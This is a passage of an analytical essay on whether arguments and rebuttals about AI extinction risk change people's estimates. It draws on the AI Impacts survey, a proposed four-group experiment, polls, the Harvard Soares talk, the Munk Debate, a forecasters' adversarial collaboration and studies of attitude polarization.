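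To include button answers in the mean, Grace counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, so 5–25% became about 11% (√(5 × 25)). The median first estimate was also 11%, while the mean was 24%. Using each range's midpoint (15% for 5–25%) instead of its geometric mean would change the size of the average rise, but not the number of people who moved up or down.

Grace and Young introduced the music control, like the other texts, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising probabilities but third from the top for being compelling. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3. Some people may have meant that the text made a good case for AI's future in music, which it arguably did. Ratings of how compelling an argument is can therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's p(doom), and the same is probably true of ratings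 of rebuttals.

The ranking by change in probability deserves little weight either. If the 500 people in the main round were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument and only about 16 changed their answer. The arguments that raised estimates most were about people using AI to impose their own values, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for human control. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent ranked lower. This order fits the Quinnipiac University Poll's finding that more adults worry about humans misusing AI than about autonomous AI, but with so few readers per argument, the match could be luck.

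### Why would estimates fall below where they started?

If a rebuttal only showed that an argument was mistaken, readers should end up roughly where they began. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, reads an argument and then learns that it fails has no new reason to drop to 10%. If the counterarguments caused the fall in the AI Impacts survey, they did more than cancel the arguments above them.

Some counterarguments could have given people new reasons to be less worried than before. AI Impacts answers the argument that AI would dominate humans as humans dominate animals by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, and that powerful countries generally don't wipe out weaker ones. Someone who had never thought about this might reasonably lower their estimate of the risk. Other counterarguments only point to a gap in the argument. For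 example, the sole reply to the argument about competition between AI systems is that AI's effect on competitive situations is unclear, which gives a reader much less reason to become less worried.

Readers may also have assumed that the survey presented the best available argument for AI risk and, when that argument seemed to fail, concluded that the whole case was weaker than they had supposed. Grace and Young deliberately included arguments they thought were poor, so this could have happened often.

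The content of the replies may also have hardly mattered. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' results suggested that the "mere existence" of a counterargument might lower estimates, since it shows people that the claim is disputed. The reader proposed following each counterargument with a response. If estimates then rose, people might just be agreeing with whichever side they read last. In the survey, the counterarguments came last and often outnumbered the argument they answered, with up to three for a single argument in the published list.

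The same reader also offered an explanation based on the figures people saw. One of the ten arguments appealed to expert opinion and gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the probability of human extinction. The published list gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. More than half of participants had started above 5%, so those among them who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates. Psychologists call the effect of a stated number on people's estimates *anchoring*, though these participants may simply have learned from the experts' figures. The reader also suspected that people report a higher p(doom) than they believe, which would make their answers easier to lower.

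This explains quite well why the expert argument did worst in the main round. It can't explain much of the reversal between rounds, because the expert argument was only one of at least ten. If the 40 people who saw counterarguments were spread evenly across the arguments, about four read it. Removing four people who moved down would still leave 17 who moved down and 7 who moved up. The main round also included the expert argument, yet estimates in that round rose overall.

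Anchoring still matters when researchers test rebuttals. A text that quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% could raise the estimate of a reader who starts at 2% and lower that of a reader who starts at 50%. If only one of the two texts, the extinction argument or the rebuttal, includes a number, the experiment tests the effect of the number along with the reasoning.

### Four random groups would isolate the rebuttal's effect

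To find out what a rebuttal does, researchers could randomly divide people into four groups. One would read neither text, one only the extinction argument, one only the rebuttal, and one both. The average outcome in each group then follows from a single equation:

outcome = a + bA + cR + dAR

A is 1 for people who read the argument and 0 for everyone else, and R is defined the same way for the rebuttal. AR is the product of A and R, so it equals 1 only for people who read both. The table continues the earlier invented example, in which the control group had a mean p(doom) of 22.5%.

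| Group | Mean p(doom), invented | In the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 22.5% | a |
| Argument only | 28.5% | a + b |
| Rebuttal only | 19.5% | a + c |
| Both | 22.5% | a + b + c + d |

The coefficient *a* is the baseline, here 22.5%. The coefficient *b* is the effect of the argument alone, a rise of 6 points, and *c* is the effect of the rebuttal alone, a fall of 3 points. The coefficient *d*, called the *interaction*, is the effect of reading both minus the sum of the two separate effects. If the separate effects simply added together, the figure for people who read both would be 25.5% (22.5 + 6 − 3). It was 22.5%, so *d* is −3 points.

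People who read both texts have A, R and AR all equal to 1, so their average is a + b + c + d. Subtracting the control group's average, *a*, leaves b + c + d, the effect of reading both texts rather than neither. In the example, this effect is zero (6 − 3 − 3).

Among people who have read the argument, the rebuttal changes concern by *c* + *d*, or −6 points, which offsets the whole rise. Among people who haven't read it, the rebuttal lowers concern by only 3 points. *d* could be negative because a reply means more to someone who has just read the original claim. If *d* were positive, the rebuttal would work less well next to the argument, perhaps because readers can see which points it fails to answer.

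A study without the rebuttal-only group could still measure the offset, but it could not separate *c* from *d* or test whether a rebuttal ever raises concern by itself. A rebuttal could quite possibly do so, because it has to describe the danger to dismiss it, and someone who had never thought about AI causing extinction would learn of the idea from the rebuttal.

The AI Impacts survey had groups similar to two of these, argument only and both, but it ran them at different times with different people. The group that read the music text roughly stood in for the group that reads neither, and nobody read a counterargument alone. The fall among people who saw counterarguments suggests that b + c + d was negative, but the survey had no matching control group to confirm this.

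A good experiment would also give every group the same amount to read, adding unrelated text where needed. Otherwise, people who read both the argument and the rebuttal would have the longest survey, and fatigue could affect their answers. It is harder to remove demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researcher wants, because the study's aim is less obvious to people who read both sides than to people who read only the extinction argument. Some of the reduction in concern attributed to the rebuttal might therefore come from people trying less to please the researcher.

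Cost may be one reason nobody seems to have run this experiment. Suppose p(doom) estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, and adjusting for people's first answers, which correlate at 0.8 with their second, reduces this to 15. Researchers would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point effect of the argument alone. They would need about 800 per group to detect the 3-point interaction, because it is half the size and combines the random error of four groups instead of two. If the argument raised p(doom) by only 1.3 points, as in the AI Impacts survey, detecting that effect would take about 2,100 people per group. An academic budget could still cover any of these studies, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than any of them would need in total.

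### What research on competing messages predicts

Political scientists have tested how opposing messages combine on other subjects. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked people about a proposal to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied which *frames* people saw. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration, such as free speech or public safety for the rally. Chong and Druckman had tested the frames beforehand to see which ones people considered strong.

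The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. When people saw two strong opposing frames, the effects tended to cancel, leaving opinion near where it would have been with neither. When a strong frame was paired with an opposing weak one, opinion generally moved toward the strong frame's position, and the weak frame sometimes backfired.

If an extinction argument and its rebuttal are equally strong, b + c + d in the equation should be roughly zero. A strong argument shown with a weak rebuttal should have an effect close to *b*, or larger than *b* if the rebuttal backfires. A weak argument shown with a strong rebuttal should push concern below the baseline. The AI Impacts survey fits this last case if its counterarguments were stronger than its arguments, but nobody measured their strength. The music result suggests that measuring it would be difficult, because the ratings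 researchers use to judge strength did not correspond closely to changes in p(doom).

Frames also differ from rebuttals. Someone who defends the rally on grounds of free speech can accept that it could turn violent and still think it should be allowed. Similarly, someone can say that extinction distracts from present harms without denying that AI could cause extinction. But someone who says that humans could switch off a dangerous system is denying a step in the argument. Readers who accept this should see less danger, so this kind of reply may lower p(doom) more than research on frames would predict.

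The order of messages also matters, especially when time passes between them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who thought about the information more deliberately held on to the opinion they had formed first.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly the first message fades. Suppose an argument adds 6 points to p(doom), a rebuttal subtracts 6, and half of either effect disappears within two weeks. Someone who reads both on the same day ends up where they started. Someone who reads the rebuttal two weeks after the argument ends up 3 points lower, or 3 points higher if the order is reversed. Researchers who only show both texts in one sitting might therefore conclude that the two sides cancel, when in practice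 the side people heard last would have the advantage.

To test whether order matters, researchers could reverse it for half of the group that reads both texts. Other groups could read the second text two weeks after the first. The AI Impacts survey always put the argument first, so it can't show whether its counterarguments did well because of their content or because they came after the argument.

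### Polls that give both sides before asking

Several recent polls have given people arguments on both sides of an AI question, mostly about regulation. They generally show both sides to every respondent, so they measure what people think after hearing objections but not how much the objections changed their minds.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most of the policy questions were forced choices that set each option against its strongest objection. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules at all, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. The option with required safeguards won all six forced choices that the institute highlights.

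Support this lopsided makes it unlikely that voters back standards only because they have never heard an objection. The objections could still have reduced support, for example from 85% to the observed 78%, or they could have had no effect. The AI Policy Institute could measure the effect by leaving the objections out for a random half of respondents. Its staff also chose which objection counted as the strongest, and opponents of regulation might have chosen a different one.

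The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland uses a longer format, a 20-minute questionnaire that gives people background on each AI policy, then arguments for and against it. In a Maryland poll that asked people to judge such arguments before choosing a policy, CISSM, the university's center for security studies, found that arguments for regulation scored 77–84%, well above the arguments against. One opposing argument was that companies can respond to risks faster than government can. After judging the arguments, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

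Neither poll shows how seeing both sides affects belief in extinction risk. Someone who thinks AI has zero chance of causing extinction could still want government tests because of biased decisions or security flaws, both of which the Maryland proposal mentions. A person might also fully accept an extinction argument but oppose a regulation they expect to fail.

Other studies pair the risks of AI with its benefits. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, majorities of Americans judged the benefits of highly advanced AI to be good reasons to develop it and the risks to be good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop it. Many people evidently accept both cases, which is consistent, because a cure for cancer would not make a rogue AI less dangerous. Hearing about the benefits may change what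 people want done about AI without changing their p(doom). The headlines about AI's benefits that Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned in their experiments are therefore not a rebuttal.

In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the company Engagious tested a script in favor of AI safety and an opposing "techno-optimistic" one. Respondents did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about rapidly improving health, and Engagious itself describes the script as a collection of weak arguments. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that such a weak script would do little to offset a strong extinction argument, and might even make it more persuasive. The test is therefore little evidence of what a good rebuttal could do. Some conservative men raised a more serious objection, that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. They were objecting to a remedy rather than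 disputing the danger, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Chatbots could argue either side

The studies of extinction arguments don't compare people who saw only the argument with people who also saw a rebuttal. Field showed nobody a rebuttal, and Kestin and Soares presented both sides to their whole Harvard audience. Chatbot experiments on other subjects come closer to making this comparison.

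In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Choosing uncertain people avoids comparing believers who hear a rebuttal with skeptics who hear an argument, two groups that differ in many other ways. The same method could work for AI extinction arguments, with a chatbot making the case to some undecided people and rebutting it to others.

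That experiment had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something else. Researchers could not safely assume the same of p(doom), since slider users in the AI Impacts survey often changed their answers simply because they couldn't reproduce them. Comparing only an argument group with a rebuttal group would also give just the difference between them, b − c, without showing clearly how much each side contributed. A 12-point difference could mean that the argument added 10 points and the rebuttal removed 2, or that the argument added 2 and the rebuttal removed 10.

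The control group would also need to talk to a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with one about travel, because half of the twelve policy topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and a conversation on any subject might shift those views. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of 402 Americans in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested the effect of contact alone. They randomly assigned some participants to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot, which did not have to argue for anything, before answering questions about AI, including whether they worried that it would take over the world.

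AI safety advocates have built a chatbot that argues that AI poses an extinction risk, but their evidence that it persuades people is weak. Users rate how much it changed their minds, and according to *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, some give it zero because they already agreed. Users who leave a rating may also differ from those who don't.

In a randomized experiment, the same AI model could argue that AI poses an extinction risk, that it doesn't, or each in turn. Both sides would have an equally skilled advocate, which is hard to arrange with articles by different writers. But a chatbot responds to each person's objections, so even the group assigned only the extinction argument would see rebuttals whenever a skeptical participant raised them. Researchers would have to read the transcripts to see how one-sided the conversations were.

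## Do live debates and long exchanges bring people closer together?

None of the evidence in this section comes from a randomized experiment, so people's views may have changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard. But people in these cases got far more of both sides than a survey text can include: an hour at a public talk, a full debate between four experts, and a two-month exchange between forecasters. In the AI Impacts survey, people who read a few lines of counterargument mostly lowered their p(doom). The longer exchanges give some idea of whether people who start far apart move closer together.

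### At Harvard, newcomers moved most

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On March 11, 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University summarizing the book's argument to about 180 people. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then led a 35-minute conversation, raising counterarguments and questions collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

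Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people, whose mean p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 chose a higher range than before, 6 a lower one, and 54 the same one. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur about 0.01% of the time. Random changes of mind are therefore unlikely to explain the shift, but social pressure could.

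The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the topic:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

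The remaining participant had heard nothing at all about the topic before, and moved up.

Before the event, familiarity with the topic did not correlate significantly with p(doom). Afterward, people who knew more tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.01). This is a form of polarization, since groups that began with roughly similar estimates ended further apart, even though most people who changed their estimates moved in the same direction.

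The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. People who had read a lot about AI risk had probably already taken Soares's main points into account. But if hearing those points raised p(doom) permanently, well-read people should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, and they didn't. Perhaps their concern had risen once and then faded, or they had since come across good rebuttals. In either case, the newcomers' estimates might also come down over time or as they hear more. It's also possible that the newcomers who chose to attend were unusually worried for people who knew so little.

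Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A person whose opinion had just changed a lot might feel they had known little, while someone unimpressed by the talk might feel more like an expert. Asking beforehand would have ruled this out.

The experts' average fell by 4 points because two of the ten lowered their answers, by about 40 points in total and probably by one answer range each. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That may be true of the two who moved, but the other eight gave the same answer as before, much as the machine learning experts in Field's study hardly changed their views after a short reading.

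People also became more confident in their estimates. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among those who had heard only a little before. Confidence tended to rise more among people whose p(doom) rose more, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had really changed their minds. This is weak evidence, since someone who raised their estimate to fit in with the others might report more confidence too. Spending an hour on almost any unfamiliar subject would also probably make people feel surer of their opinions about it.

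### How far does the Harvard result generalize?

The Harvard audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. The median attendee chose the 40–60% range, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But people who spend an evening at a talk based on a book with that title are also likely to be open to its argument.

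Only about half of the audience is in the matched sample. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it. If many of them left early or lost interest because the talk had not convinced them, the average rise among everyone who started the survey would have been smaller.

Soares, the speaker hoping to persuade the audience, also co-wrote the book and the study. The survey was anonymous and asked identical questions before and after, which limits how much his roles could have affected the answers. But the organizers told participants that they would compare views before and after the event, so people knew what was being measured.

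Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided. Kestin did raise objections, but Soares could answer each one as it came up, and nobody on stage had come to defend the skeptical position. In the AI Impacts survey, the counterarguments came last. That order might explain why estimates mostly fell in the survey and rose at Harvard, though the two audiences also differed in almost every other way.

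### The Munk Debate put skeptics on stage

Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a more balanced contest on June 22, 2023, on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the resolution against Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short reply, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

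The two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed about a lot. LeCun accepted that AI could eventually exceed human intelligence but argued that people would keep it under control and wouldn't build it if it were unsafe. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time and argued that talk of extinction distracts from present risks. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, speculated that the contrast with Mitchell helped LeCun by making him seem moderate. Von Wendt strongly favored the other side and was surprised that it appeared to lose.

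Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. The video showed 61% agreeing, but the organizers later published a tally of 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a 3-point swing against the resolution and a win for the skeptics.

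An announcement from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But a net swing doesn't show how many people switched, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 people voted both times. All three of these cases would produce the published result:

| Invented case | Switched from yes to no | Switched from no to yes | Share who switched |
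|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible switches | 30 | 0 | 3% |
| Same share of each side switches | 59 | 29 | 9% |
| Most possible switches | 360 | 330 | 69% |

In the middle case, the teams are equally persuasive in that each wins over about 9% of the people who began on the other side. The skeptics still win the vote because they start with twice as many opponents to convert. Scoring a debate by its swing therefore favors whichever side begins in the minority, so a 3-point swing is poor evidence that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments.

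The swing may not reflect anyone changing sides. It isn't clear how many people voted by email, or whether those who did were typical of the audience. If 500 people chosen at random from a much larger audience had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about 4 points in either direction.

A yes-or-no vote also misses most changes in p(doom). Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 10% might still think AI poses an existential threat and vote the same way twice, while someone who went from 3% to 2% might switch votes. The debaters used very different thresholds. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

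One reader who commented on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved toward Bengio's position, mostly because the skeptics had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with. The net result doesn't show this kind of change. The comment is one person's account, but it matches the pattern at Harvard, where people with the least prior exposure moved furthest.

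### Later debates measured something else

The Soho Forum, a New York debate series, avoids a problem with the Munk Debate by counting only people who vote both before and after. This prevents a change in who votes from looking like a change of opinion. Epstein explains the rule in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* and acknowledges that people can still game it. For example, a committed supporter could vote "undecided" at the start and for their own side at the end, which would look like a conversion.

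The undecided option also affects what a win means, because the side that gains the most votes wins. Suppose an audience starts with 40% for a resolution, 30% against and 30% undecided, and ends with 52% for, 46% against and 2% undecided. The opponents win because they gained 16 points and the supporters gained 12. But nearly all the undecided people have now taken a side, so the audience is more divided than before, which the size of the winner's gain doesn't measure.

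The Soho Forum has also debated AI extinction directly, but its resolution combined two questions. According to Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe debated whether AI threatens human survival in a way "that must be actively addressed by government". Someone who accepted the extinction argument but distrusted government would have to vote no, so even a large swing in the vote could reflect a change of mind about regulation rather than extinction.

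Audience participation at newer events can measure belief even less directly. At a live debate that Shapira hosted on whether AI will doom humanity, challengers came on stage one at a time, and the next one took over if half of the audience raised flags. The flags show when the audience has tired of a speaker, which may have little to do with whether it agrees.

### Two months of discussion between forecasters

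The longest exchange came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk.

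*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this suspicion. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

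The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for events that might change their minds. Researchers call this format an *adversarial collaboration*. If anything, it favored the concerned side, because the skeptics had extra reading on AI risk and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the subject. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

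| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

An existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. This is narrower than p(doom), which also covers futures in which many people survive but AI has permanently taken control. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), objected that this focus on extinction could be misleading. Greenblatt shared most of the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes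 from AI in general.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. But the skeptics' arguments don't seem to have caused much of the drop in the concerned group's estimates. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, which isn't obviously a reason to worry less. The sixth gave no explanation. The study had no control group of similar researchers, so it's unclear whether estimates would have fallen anyway.

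### What they still disagreed about

The two groups seemed to understand each other's arguments. At the end, each could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other group had put them. Both groups mentioned the skeptics' points that killing everyone is very hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Both also mentioned the concerned group's points that AI is advancing quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human goals, and that competition may make developers careless. However, a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

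The two groups also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the median estimate was 30% among skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

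The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1% for the median skeptic, so the dispute went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that a difference in how the groups judged evidence lay beneath these disagreements. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what often happened to large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Most skeptics said that seeing AI behave dangerously would move them more than another argument would.

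The researchers tried to find out which events would bring the groups together. Participants and staff proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates. One of the best was whether a testing organization such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

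Arithmetic explains part of this. People's current estimate should equal the average estimate they expect to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that would put the current estimate above 0.1%. Skeptics this confident can expect only small changes on average, although they might still be surprised. AI has already surprised forecasters by reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected a gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030. Estimates from spring 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to where either group stands now.

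Some skeptics were concerned even though they gave low probabilities. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People can evidently disagree widely about the probability and still agree that the danger deserves serious attention.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also tend to have limited effects on participants' beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs in about 34% of responses, described none in 24%, and said it was complicated in about 41%. Those scholars were usually disputing theories they could test with new data. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so agreement may be harder to reach.

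### People moved, but mostly not toward each other

Many people changed their answers in these cases. At Harvard, 35 of 89 people did so in about an hour, and at least 15 of the 22 forecasters revised theirs over two months. The direction seems to have depended on the setting. Concern rose when a committed advocate answered the objections, and may have fallen slightly when skeptics had equal time. That comparison is only suggestive, because the audiences and questions were so different.

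The evidence for convergence is much weaker. Kestin and Soares found that first estimates did not significantly predict who shifted, so there is no sign that people who started low rose more than those who started high.

The published vote at the Munk Debate moved from 67–33 to 64–36, which suggests that the audience ended slightly more divided. Two voters picked at random would disagree 44% of the time under the first split and 46% under the second. A minority that gains ground in a debate makes the audience more divided, at least until it wins over more than half.

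The forecasters came closest to converging, but the result depends on whether we compare medians or means. The gap between the group medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. But both groups' means fell by about 15%, so the concerned group's mean was still more than 50 times the skeptics'. With eleven people in each group, one or two high estimates can shift a mean a lot. Still, we would expect both means to fall by a similar proportion if everyone had heard the same reassuring news, but not if each side had been persuading the other.

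## Does hearing the arguments push groups further apart?

The forecasters who argued about AI risk for two months ended up slightly closer together, at least by their medians. Many psychologists would have expected the opposite because of *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. If the extinction argument convinces worried readers and the rebuttal convinces skeptical ones, reading both could push the two groups further apart.

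Experiments on other subjects suggest that it is uncommon for arguments to push groups further apart when researchers measure people's views before and after and include a control group. The largest AI experiment to test for polarization also found little, but that experiment was about jobs. For extinction arguments, the published results mostly leave out the comparisons needed to tell whether groups moved apart, and most of the experiments were too small to make those comparisons reliably.

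### Students who read the same evidence reported moving apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The participants were 24 supporters and 24 opponents with strong, consistent views, chosen from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. They saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms.

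Students rated the quality of each study from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. When asked how their views had changed, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found a likely reason for the lopsided ratings. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and raised more objections to them. The students' earlier answers fit this account. After seeing only the result that favored deterrence, both groups reported becoming more favorable to the death penalty, and after seeing only the opposite result, less favorable. The groups diverged once they had read the details and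 criticisms. A long exchange about AI might polarize people more than a headline, since it gives each side more to object to.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarization doesn't have to come from bias. Suppose two people learn that AI systems are improving faster than expected. One believes that more capable systems will understand human wishes better, and the other believes they will be harder to control. The first could reasonably become less worried and the second more worried.

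### Balanced information about nanotechnology divided people by their values

Most people have firm opinions about the death penalty, but nanotechnology was as unfamiliar in 2006 as AI extinction arguments were to much of the public in 2023. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes an experiment in which 81% of Americans in the main sample had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Even so, 89% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

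About 1,500 people gave their opinions on nanotechnology without further information, and another 350 first read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. Reading these made no significant difference overall. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks was 53% among people who had not read the paragraphs and 57% among those who had.

The researchers had also asked about people's values. They expected *individualists*, who dislike interference with markets, to doubt claims about technological risk, because such claims can justify regulation. They expected *communitarians*, who put more weight on collective interests, to be more receptive. Similarly, they expected *egalitarians* to be more receptive than people who favor social hierarchy. The table shows average ratings on a four-point scale, where higher ratings mean more benefit relative to risk.

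| Group | No information | Two paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical outlook | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |

The gap between individualists and communitarians grew from 0.08 points to 0.19, and the two groups switched places. Liberals and conservatives also switched places, which put them in a more familiar political order, but the gap between them shrank slightly, from 0.12 points to 0.09.

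Only 350 of the experiment's 1,850 participants read the paragraphs, so the evidence is weaker than the full sample size would suggest. Kahan and Rejeski report one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The result for individualists and communitarians was significant at the 5% level, equivalent to 10% in an ordinary two-tailed test. The result for egalitarians and people with a hierarchical outlook was significant only at the 10% level, equivalent to 20% in a two-tailed test.

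### Opposed groups often move in the same direction

Guess and Coppock ran three randomized experiments to test whether information pushes people away from the side it supports. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans read evidence for or against gun control, or no evidence. Another 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and 683 read reports about the death penalty adapted from the 1979 experiment. They estimated 24 effects, grouping people by their prior beliefs. In 23 of the 24, people moved in the direction of the information, although only 11 of the effects were statistically significant.

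The minimum-wage experiment is the most useful for judging two-sided exposure, because some people watched a video from each side and others watched two *placebo* videos about routine legal requirements. Afterward, everyone said what the hourly minimum wage should be. These estimates adjust for people's first answers and other characteristics:

| Starting view | One video from each side, compared with placebo | Two videos for a higher wage, compared with one from each side | Two videos against, compared with one from each side |
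|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$0.46 | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$0.49 | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

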